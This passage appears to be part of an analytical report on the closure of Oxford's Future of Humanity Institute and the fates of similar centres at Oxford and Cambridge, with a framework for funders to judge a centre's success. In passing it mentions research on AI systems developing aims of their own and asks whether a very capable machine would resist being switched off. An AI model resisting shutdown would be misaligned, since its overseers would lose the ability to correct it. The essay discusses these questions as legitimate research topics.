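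FHI's senior staff spent these years looking for a way to save it. They discussed hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough gives no evidence for this.

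In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why Oxford closed it

The Faculty has never published its reasons. The university told the Oxford Times, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and said that it had decided to close FHI after such consideration. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution to the field and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work, but it gave no reason for the decision. Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions and received the same statement. The philosopher who had chaired the Faculty since 2018 declined to be interviewed.

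The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" (roughly, administrative capacity) to manage FHI. He asked whether the 1996 email had influenced the decision, and the university said it had not. Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted his account.

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also admits that FHI neglected its relationship with the Faculty and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had become a large one. It held very few planning meetings and gave little weight to structure, which sometimes backfired.

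Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI manager who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, had made similar criticisms three years earlier. He resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter is better evidence than a memoir because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while FHI could still change. Someone else passed it to the Faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back administratively by about a year.

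Ough found other people who thought FHI had caused some of its own trouble. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff committed small offences, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without completing risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly bill. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to tell the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy, which FHI's staff say was badly received.

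Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, says the Faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. A faculty has less reason to put up with an institute's unpaid bills if it gets no credit for the institute's best work.

Most of these accounts come from people who worked at FHI. Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, also funds the magazine that published Ough's article, though the article is not flattering to Bostrom. The Oxford Times and 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* relied largely on FHI's statements, so they do little to confirm those statements.

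Former staff believed that the freezes were meant to throttle FHI, but the Faculty's administrators may instead have been overloaded. They had to deal with many of those 308 emails on top of their other work. Every new donation brought their small office more contracts, expenses and visas to process, and if the donor paid low overheads, the Faculty had little money to hire help. That would explain why it stopped fundraising as well as hiring, since refusing donations reduces a university's work but does not save it money. It also fits the reason Bostrom says he was given. But it does not explain why the Faculty, having accepted the £13.3 million, could not use some of it to hire more administrators. Only the Faculty could settle this, and it has not explained its reasons.

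### What GovAI gained and gave up

GovAI left Oxford while FHI was under the freeze. It may have left to escape the Faculty's rules or to let its founder, Allan Dafoe, work at DeepMind. After leaving, it could hire as fast as its funding allowed. Candidates no longer needed to come from a discipline that an appointment panel recognised, and GovAI could take a grant to hire outside engineers without asking a philosophy faculty. By August 2025 it was almost as big as the whole of FHI at its peak.

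In return, GovAI had to arrange its own payroll, accounts and legal advice, which a university provides for its centres, and make someone responsible for them. It also gave up the chance to award degrees and the use of Oxford's name, which had helped FHI reach ministers and parliaments before the subject was respectable. GovAI needed the name less in 2021, because FHI had already spent four years making AI governance known.

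The separation was also gradual. GovAI at first shared a building and its acting director with FHI, so staff could keep seeing their old colleagues while they found out whether the new organisation worked. A team that leaves after its host has let the team's contracts run out has no such trial period.

GovAI also had a subject that suits an independent organisation. Governments and companies want advice on AI policy and can use a good report whether or not its author works at a university. A group of philosophers who study how to value future generations would have fewer readers outside universities and would lose more by leaving.

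### GPI's closure

GPI seemed better suited to Oxford. Ough calls it "more academically legible" than FHI, meaning that other academics could easily see what it was doing, and notes that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. Its staff published widely in philosophy and economics journals. It held 20 academic workshops and ran a programme that prepared young economists for doctorates. Global Priorities Institute lists 14 places its alumni went on to, including MIT, Stanford and two at Chicago.

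GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. It gave no reason on its closing page, but wrote that it expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue the work.

Money may have been a factor in GPI's closure. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to GPI totalling £2,395,000 for operational costs, some time after an award in February 2023. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy lost interest, though an institute that relies on one donor for its running costs can close when that happens. GPI's leaders may also have decided that their work was finished, or Oxford may have wanted the institute to end.

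GPI also borrowed its second director from another university. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt explains that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Hilary Greaves, the founding director, and would return in the autumn to teach. This is a good way to get an experienced academic without creating a permanent post, but a director on leave has a job to return to at another university and limited time to win allies at the new one.

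### Cambridge's route

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) in 2023, grouping CSER and CFI with a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). ITH teaches master's and doctoral students, which gives Cambridge a reason to keep lecturers even when a research grant ends. FHI's researchers, by contrast, had no duty to teach. Bostrom had wanted to protect them from such distractions, but having no teaching duties also meant that the Faculty could close the institute without cancelling a course.

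CSER's main course is a one-year master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, with a first intake planned for October 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024), an advertisement for two people to lead the course, describes it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. Students learn about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and disasters, according to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate*. CFI has a master's course in AI ethics and society, for which Cambridge had earlier recruited a teacher on a twelve-month contract (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*).

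In 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, two in each of its three centres. CSER gained Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies AI's effects on democratic institutions. CFI gained Dorian Peters, who works on ethical design, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the social science of AI. CHIA gained Ariel Goldstein, a cognitive scientist, and Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI. Their subjects are easier to teach than FHI's were, but only some concern machines far more capable than today's.

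CFI's two lecturers have more security than CSER's. Cambridge advertised CFI's posts as permanent in *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) and *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*. In July 2025 it advertised a third permanent post, shared between CFI and the Department of Engineering, in *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025). CSER's posts, including another that Cambridge advertised in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, had funding for only a few years. The terms of CHIA's two new posts are unclear.

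| Post | Centre | Contract as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, social science of AI | CFI | Permanent |
| Assistant professor, AI and ethical design | CFI | Permanent |
| Assistant professor, responsible machine learning | CFI and the Department of Engineering | Permanent |
| Two assistant professors to lead the new MPhil | CSER | Fixed-term, with funds for four years at first |
| Assistant professor to start by September 2026 | CSER | Fixed-term, with funds for three years at first |
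| Teaching associate for the MPhil | CSER | Fixed-term |
| Director | CSER | One year at first |
| Research professor and executive director | CFI | One year of cover, three days a week |

The salaries hardly differ. In late 2024, an assistant professor could expect £45,585 to £57,696 at CSER and £46,485 to £58,596 in a permanent post at CFI. The post shared with Engineering is probably the safest, because that department would still need someone to teach machine learning if CFI closed.

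CSER's chances of getting permanent posts depend partly on its MPhil course. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*, an advertisement from late 2024, offered one year at first, to allow time to make the case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of the MPhil. The new director would also have to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". So twelve years after CSER began, Cambridge still did not regard its future as settled.

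Fees can pay for teachers more easily than for a research centre. Suppose a centre keeps £10,000 of each master's student's fee, though the true figure may be much lower once the university has taken its share. An assistant professor in the middle of CSER's 2024 scale costs about £67,000 a year with on-costs of 30 per cent, so about 14 students a year would pay for two and about 20 would pay for three. Replacing a grant of £1 million a year would take 100 students. With that many students, the lecturers would spend most of their time teaching, and the centre would have to hire more of them.

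Teaching also takes time from research. CSER's assistant professors have to design courses, supervise dissertations, set and mark exams, and help with administration. FHI would probably not have spent five years on the book that became *Superintelligence* if Bostrom had had to mark essays every summer. But some of CSER's students may go on to do research, as FHI's scholars did, and student fees cover part of the cost of finding these future researchers.

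The centres have also changed leaders quickly. CSER (2023) announced Matthew Connelly, a Columbia University historian, as director from July 2023, but by November 2024 he was leaving to become a vice dean at Columbia. Sonja Amadae, a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*), succeeded him in March 2025. The post was originally offered for one year, but she was still director in May 2026. At CHIA, Ramit Debnath became executive director in March 2026 (CHIA, 2026).

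Like Vivalt at GPI, Connelly and Amadae both came from posts at other universities. Having a permanent job elsewhere makes it easier to accept a short directorship and to leave it. Short directorships make it hard for a centre to keep the friendships across the university that Sandberg thinks FHI lacked.

### What pays for CFI after its first grant

CFI's ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust began when the centre launched in October 2016, so it should be ending now. Neither Cambridge nor the Trust appears to have published how CFI will cover its general running costs from late 2026. The grant may last somewhat longer if CFI had money left over from its slow first year and the Trust lets it spend that money.

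The Trust's scheme pays a centre up to £1 million a year for between five and ten years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call*, so CFI received the largest yearly sum for the longest term. Proposals must not duplicate existing work of a similar size at university research centres. A new bid from CFI would therefore need a different subject, or at least a convincing case that the old one now needs a new centre.

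CFI has other income, but most of it seems to be for particular people or projects. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, has paid for a programme on social justice and digital technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant to the Desirable Digitalisation (Part Time, Fixed Term)*. The British government's research funding agency supports at least one of CFI's fellows. Cambridge also invites donations from the public in *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, though small gifts are unlikely to replace £1 million a year.

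The permanent lectureships are the best evidence that CFI will continue, because they commit Cambridge beyond the end of the Leverhulme money, even if CFI shrinks or changes its name. The fixed-term researchers have no such protection, so CFI could survive as a group of lecturers and their students after most of its postdoctoral posts have gone. The university would consider that a success, but it might disappoint a donor who wanted research on long-run questions.

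CFI has divided its leadership. Its academic director, Stephen Cave, also co-directs ITH, so Cambridge created a part-time executive directorship to cover much of his work at CFI. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* lists fundraising and overseeing a "growing portfolio of teaching programmes" among the duties. Rachel Adams, who founded and runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, now holds the post, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The post is three days a week, which is little time to replace £1 million a year. But because Cave helps run the larger institute, CFI at least has someone senior where Cambridge decides about space, posts and money, which FHI never had in its faculty.

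As of 2026, the executive director works with partner groups at Imperial College London and Berkeley. Oxford, where Bostrom was originally to lead a group, is no longer a partner.

### Five centres and many possible causes

| Centre | Host | Teaching | Type of post | Main funder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Scholarships and a training programme, but no degree of its own | Mostly contracts of two or three years | Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Closed April 2024 |
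| GovAI | FHI until 2021, none since | Fellowships | Employed outside the university since 2021 | Grants and donations | Independent and larger than when it left |
| GPI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Summer fellowships and preparation for economics doctorates | Not clear | Open Philanthropy paid a large part of its running costs | Closed July 2025, no reason given |
| CSER | Cambridge, within ITH | Master's degree planned from October 2025, and doctoral students through ITH | Recent lectureships fixed-term | Several project funders and donors | Open, seeking permanent posts |
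| CFI | Cambridge, within ITH | Master's degrees, and doctoral students through ITH | Some permanent lectureships, many fixed-term research posts | Leverhulme Trust, 2016 to 2026 | Open, with no published replacement for its core grant |

Of the five centres, only CSER and CFI offer master's degrees, and only they are still inside their university. This suggests that teaching may help a centre survive, but there are ten ways to choose two centres out of five, so there would be a one in ten chance of this pattern even if survival had nothing to do with teaching. CSER and CFI are also the only two in Cambridge, so the pattern equally supports the theory that Cambridge is a better host than Oxford. CHAI slightly favours the teaching theory, because it is open in Berkeley and its professors teach in ordinary departments.

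The dates weaken the argument that teaching helped these centres stay in the university. CSER had been open for more than a decade before its MPhil began, and CFI had Leverhulme funding throughout. Their courses may matter more over the next ten years than they did over the last ten. The university may also let only secure centres start degrees, in which case the teaching would result from its support.

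The cases can rule out some simple explanations. FHI had money it could not spend, so a lack of donors does not explain its closure. GPI closed even though it had published papers in respected journals. A centre can survive leaving its university, as GovAI did, but other groups may have left and disappeared without anyone recording it.

A centre on the long-term future of AI may close for reasons unrelated to its subject, since institutes in other fields close too. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, which works mainly in the arts and humanities, because the institute was not financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). Universities find it hard to keep interdisciplinary institutes when money is short, because no department needs them to teach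 its students.

### Early signs of trouble

Most of FHI's difficulties were visible before the Faculty stopped renewing contracts. Someone running or funding a centre could watch for these:

- The centre has money that it cannot spend because its host will not or cannot process appointments. FHI was in this position soon after 2018.
- Routine payments take months, and the number of emails needed for each one keeps growing.
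- The host starts to require special permission for things that used to be ordinary, such as replacing a researcher who has left. Bostrom remembers new rules and procedures accumulating by 2019 or 2020.
- Nobody senior has the job of talking to the host, or the director regards it as a distraction from research.
- The centre asks a donor to argue with the university on its behalf. By then it has probably failed to persuade the people it deals with every week.
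- One or two administrators hold everything together by working absurd hours, and nobody could replace them.
- A core grant has less than two years left and there is no agreed successor. CFI's founders saw this danger in advance, but so far there is no public sign that anyone has removed it.
- The director's post lasts only a year at a time, so each director has little chance to finish negotiating with the university.

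A centre can have several of these problems and recover. Slow payments are common in large universities, and CSER has kept going through repeated changes of director. The list is based mainly on FHI, because GPI's last years are poorly documented. The most serious combination is unspent money and a hiring freeze, since the centre can then lose its staff while its donors are still willing to pay them.

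The timing of a centre's response matters. GovAI left while it was growing and could take its team with it. FHI also considered leaving, but many of its staff had already gone by the time those who remained were discussing rescue plans. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI was near its largest and much of its staff could still have moved together.

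## How to judge whether a centre has succeeded

A centre can stay open without achieving much. Sandberg was sad to see FHI close, but he took some comfort that it had not outlived its purpose and kept using money that others could use better. Funders need measures of success that other people can check, unlike the running score that Bostrom kept for the institute on a whiteboard. Ough reports that the number rose slowly over time and fell after setbacks, but Bostrom would say only that its workings were "shrouded in mystery".

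### Papers and citations

The easiest measure is the number of papers. FHI counted 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had another 32 in preparation. If Bostrom and his three researchers wrote all 40 and worked there throughout, each produced nearly six a year. But a funder who paid by the paper would have rewarded FHI for papers written to satisfy grants and for work on human enhancement that it later abandoned, and would have counted *Superintelligence*, which took five years, as one publication.

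Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but not that it served the centre's purpose. In 2021 Jan Brauner and colleagues, some of them at FHI, published a study in *Science* of how well government restrictions had slowed COVID-19. According to Sandberg, it became one of the ten most cited papers in the journal's history, but its citations don't measure the quality of FHI's work on AI. One such paper would also raise the institute's average citation count enough to hide dozens that nobody read.

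A paper's purpose can also be hard to tell from its text. In 2021 Michael Cohen of FHI and colleagues described a program that learns by copying a teacher. The program keeps several possible models of the teacher, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the teacher for help the rest of the time. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and another gives them 40 and 60, the program takes the first action 40 per cent of the time, takes the second 30 per cent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30 per cent. The method's purpose, explained in an online summary, was to guard against a trained program developing aims of its own. The field's usual term for this danger did not appear in the paper, so someone searching for research on the danger could easily have missed one of FHI's better results.

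### Ideas that other people use

Sandberg thinks one of the most striking parts of FHI's legacy is that so many of its concepts have become almost commonplace. One is the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that well-meaning people can do serious harm if each acts on their own judgement. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, which gives them a practical reason to consult one another first.

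Some of the other concepts on Sandberg's list are older than the institute. In 2002, Bostrom wrote about existential risk and differential technological development (developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones). In 2003, he published a paper on "astronomical waste", the value lost by delaying a vast and happy future. FHI developed and spread these ideas, but since Bostrom had them without it, they are better evidence for giving a promising philosopher time to think than for founding an institute.

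People can also adopt a term without adopting the idea behind it. A minister who calls something an "existential risk" may only mean that it is very serious. A decision that changed because of the concept is more informative, such as a laboratory's decision to revise its rules on publication.

### Former staff and new organisations

Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes that every major large language model now depends on this method. Leike did this work after his time at FHI, so the institute can claim some credit for his development as a researcher but not for the method.

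FHI has a stronger claim to credit for TruthfulQA, a test that Owain Evans helped create with two of the institute's research scholars. The test uses questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. In the original study, the more advanced models gave more false answers because they were better at copying people's mistakes. Major AI developers still use the test, according to Ough, and FHI's training programme contributed directly to it.

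Counting the people a programme has trained does not show what they went on to do. For example, a reviewer who advised donors looked at the publications of the students Open Philanthropy had chosen in 2018 and 2019 for its doctoral fellowships in AI. More than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy had not intended the fellowships only for safety research, so this does not prove that the programme failed.

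New organisations raise a similar problem. GovAI's founder and team came from FHI, so any account of FHI's achievements should include much of GovAI's early work. CSER owes less to FHI, which supplied its first executive director but not its three founders. AI Impacts is a doubtful case. Ough traces it to a project that Katja Grace began with Evans and others, and lists it among FHI's achievements. But Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in Berkeley in 2014, and it was long attached to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute there, so both institutes could count it as a success.

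### Influence on governments

Few research groups of FHI's size get as much attention from governments as it did. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General and contributed to the 2020 *Human Development Report*. In 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

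An official may invite a researcher to give advice and then not use it, or may follow advice that matches what the government would have done anyway. Sandberg writes that *The Precipice* has influenced policy in Britain and at the UN, but his examples are mostly invitations, quotations and requests for advice. These are good evidence of access but weaker evidence that a law or budget changed.

*Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, is a typical case. It recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons. A minister mentioned the report favourably in a speech. To measure its influence, someone would have to find out which recommendations the government adopted and whether officials were already planning them. The 11 authors included people from FHI, CSER and GovAI, so all three could report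 it to their donors. A donor who supported all three and added up the achievements they reported would count the report three times.

### What would have happened without the centre

These measures count what happened, but a funder wants to know how much of it the centre caused. If others would have produced the same result later, the centre should get credit only for the years in between. If the result is worth *v* a year and would otherwise have arrived *d* years later, the centre contributed *v* × *d*. For example, FHI launched its AI governance programme in 2017. If another university would have done the same in 2018, FHI brought the work forward by one year. If nobody would have started until 2023, after ChatGPT had caught governments' attention, FHI brought it forward by six. FHI's contribution would be six times as large in the second case, even though its publications would be the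 same in both.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without FHI, but an assessor can look for evidence. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 paper on machines that accept correction had three co-authors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked outside the institute. People elsewhere were already thinking about the problem, so they would probably have written something similar without FHI. By contrast, few other groups were likely to write a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. An assessor can also ask people who used a piece of research what they would have relied on without it. Their answers will be rough, but these people have less reason to exaggerate than the centre does.

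If a centre hands its topics over to other groups, its own figures understate what it achieved. Imagine a centre that publishes 50 papers a year, 20 of them by one team. If that team leaves and grows until it publishes 40 a year, the two groups together produce 70, but the centre's own total falls to 30. Something like this happened when GovAI left FHI in 2021. FHI's hiring freeze was also reducing its output at the time, so a fall in its papers could reflect a successful spin-out, a failing host or both. An assessor has to track the later work of the people who left to find out which mattered more.

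Influence can also do harm. Ough quotes Sam Altman calling *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Altman helped found OpenAI the year after the book appeared. Someone persuaded that superintelligent machines are possible and dangerous might decide to build one before a less careful person does. There is no good evidence that the book sped up AI development, and its sales figures and famous readers cannot show whether it did. If it did, some of its influence counts against FHI.

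### How closely CFI has kept to its aims

FHI was free to change its subject, but CFI won its grant with a published plan, so its later work is easier to compare with what its founders said they would do. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CFI would have the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI "at its core", alongside some near-term problems.

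By September 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity described CFI as exploring "the nature, ethics and impact" of AI, without mentioning the long term. Its description of CSER still refers to human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, a directory entry online in March 2026, says that CFI studies both short-term and long-term questions, but the wording is probably old because the entry also lists Oxford as a partner.

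| | Plans in 2015 and 2016 | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Long-term safe and beneficial AI at the core, with some near-term problems | The nature, ethics and impact of AI |
| Researchers | About ten new postdoctoral posts | About 25 people, perhaps six of them working on the governance of very advanced AI |
| Subjects | Aligning AI with human values, autonomous weapons, trust and transparency | AI ethics, design, responsible machine learning and the social science of AI |
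| Teaching | None in the announcement | Master's and doctoral programmes |

The figure of six comes from the 2025 estimate that perhaps a quarter of CFI's people worked on governing very advanced AI. The estimate leaves out anyone studying other long-run questions, such as whether machines could be conscious, so the share working on long-run questions may be higher. Still, only a minority of the centre now appears to work on them. The staff list also suggests this, though job titles are weak evidence. Eight of the first 15 academics on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's alphabetical list in May 2026 belonged to CFI, and none of their titles mentioned advanced AI or the long term. New projects at the wider institute in the summer of 2026 included "AI for Social Good" and a "Digital Wellbeing Observatory", which both sound mainly concerned with the present.

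A centre should expect some of this change as projects end. *Completed Projects*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), includes its work on regulating autonomous weapons and a project on how technologists and policymakers could develop AI responsibly. CFI could also have moved towards near-term work without changing its subject, because some subjects are no longer distant. In 2016, a study of how people might form relationships with AI systems would have been largely about the future, but researchers can now interview people who have such relationships.

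Whether the centre has succeeded therefore depends on who is judging it. The Leverhulme Trust asked for bold thinking that would change people's understanding, and did not require it to concern the distant future. Cambridge has gained courses, lecturers and a well-known research group. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* also says that CFI's research and lobbying led governments and AI businesses worldwide to introduce new measures, but the university is judging its own centre, and many other organisations were lobbying at the same time. A donor who had paid mainly for the aim that Ó hÉigeartaigh put at the core would have more reason to be disappointed.

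### What funders and independent reviewers thought

Funders see budgets and plans that outsiders do not, but a funder that renews a grant is partly judging its own earlier decision. CHAI, for example, spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept it well below its plan. Both figures were below the $2 million a year that Open Philanthropy forecast in 2016, but the funder still renewed its support. It may, sensibly, have cared more about CHAI's research and students than its size, but in that case spending was a poor test to choose.

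Academic funders offer a useful second opinion because they have less reason to share a centre's view of the future. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for an FHI project on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty without simply forbidding anything that might be dangerous. This shows that FHI could also persuade reviewers outside its usual circle of donors.

The reviewer who checked Open Philanthropy's doctoral students also compared AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. These reviews, written for donors, relied mainly on public information. They compared each organisation's recent research with its budget, and its savings with its planned spending. The reviewer gave little weight to publicity or policy work, partly because papers are easier to assess and partly because the reviewer thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers.

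In 2021 FHI's past research impressed the reviewer, who called Cohen's paper on learning from a teacher excellent. But FHI could not share its finances while the university forbade it to raise money, so a donor could not properly check it. CHAI seemed better than many organisations at reaching mainstream academics, though not all of its research concerned existential risk. The reviewer thought well of the research GovAI's team had done at FHI and expected it to continue. Many CSER researchers seemed not to focus on the long term, although a CSER paper on whether competition law would let AI companies cooperate on safety was also excellent.

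These reviews were unusually specific, and the reviewer was open about their limits. The method favoured older organisations with a record of papers. CHAI published too much for one person to read, so the reviewer summarised only a sample of its work. The reviewer also had conflicts of interest, some confidential, and told readers to assume that these might have affected any verdict.

A donor needs to know what the next gift would achieve, but comparing a centre's output with its budget shows only what past money achieved on average. FHI in 2021 is an extreme example. It already had money it could not use, so another £100,000 would probably have achieved very little, even if its research was excellent value.

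### The criticism of FHI's ideas

Other outsiders thought that FHI's success was itself the problem, because they saw the spread of its concepts as a measure of the damage it did. Cherwell, a student newspaper, reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* places human genetic enhancement and transhumanism, the project of radically improving human bodies and minds, in "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

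Part of the criticism concerns an email about race and intelligence that Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he gave a racist claim as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and believed. In his 2023 apology, he repudiated the email completely and wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can cause differences in cognitive ability. He did not reject the idea that genes might also contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was outside his expertise. According to Ough, critics including Émile Torres, who had found the email, treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority.

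Bostrom says that he first apologised within a day of sending the email, and the university's investigation later cleared him. Both points concern his character, so critics can accept them and still object to FHI's research. For instance, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a paper in 2014 on selecting embryos for higher intelligence. Its defenders can point out that historical eugenics relied on coercion, whereas parents would choose whether to select embryos. A critic can answer that millions of private choices might still produce a society that treats some people as inferior.

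In 2014 FHI's Sandberg and two colleagues warned that drugs affecting love and attraction could become a new form of "conversion" therapy for sexual minorities. The case for AI safety does not depend on approving of enhancement. Someone who rejects embryo selection can still ask whether a very capable machine would resist being switched off, and can check the argument without trusting Bostrom.

The objection to longtermism is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how FHI chose its priorities. If the future could contain 10²⁰ people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100 million lives on average, which seems to outweigh almost anything a charity could do for people alive now. A critic could reasonably say that this reasoning excuses neglecting urgent needs for the sake of a guess.

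FHI's own researchers studied this problem. In 2009 Bostrom described "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit leads someone to make an apparently irrational choice. Sandberg acknowledges that it bears on whether studying exotic existential risks is rational. Bostrom also proposed that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Someone who thought longtermism had a 20 per cent chance of being right would give it some influence but not control. This is a reasonable answer to fanaticism, though it leaves open how many delegates longtermism should have.

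An assessor should count the damage to FHI's reputation whether or not the critics are right. A former staff member told Ough that the email and the argument over the apology had harmed the institute further. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also harmed FHI, because its staff had been travelling to the Bahamas to discuss the large donations that FTX's founder planned to make. Researchers who dislike a centre's associates may avoid its subject, and an assessor who counts only papers and alumni will not detect this.

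### Questions for a funder after three, five and ten years

The funder and the centre should agree on the review questions before the first payment, because a centre can always find some success to report afterwards. The first review should not require a major result, since FHI had been open for nine years when *Superintelligence* came out.

| When | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
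| Three years | Has anyone outside the centre used its work? | A few named users who can explain what they would have done without it |
| Three years | Can the centre hire people and spend its money? | Posts filled, time taken to fill them, and money left unspent |
| Three years | Has it learned from anything that failed? | A short account of a project it dropped and why |
| Five years | Did its training make a difference? | The later work of former trainees and of applicants who narrowly missed a place |
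| Five years | Have other groups taken over any of its topics? | A separate list of what those groups have produced, with shared papers counted once |
| Five years | Do sceptics find any of its work good? | Reviews by two outsiders who reject some of its assumptions, at least one chosen by the funder |
| Ten years | Is it still working on the questions the funder paid for? | The share of staff time spent on them each year, with reasons for any change |
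| Ten years | Did it change an important decision? | Drafts from before and after its advice, and interviews with the officials or engineers involved |
| Ten years | Would the funder found it again today? | A comparison with other groups that could now do the same work |
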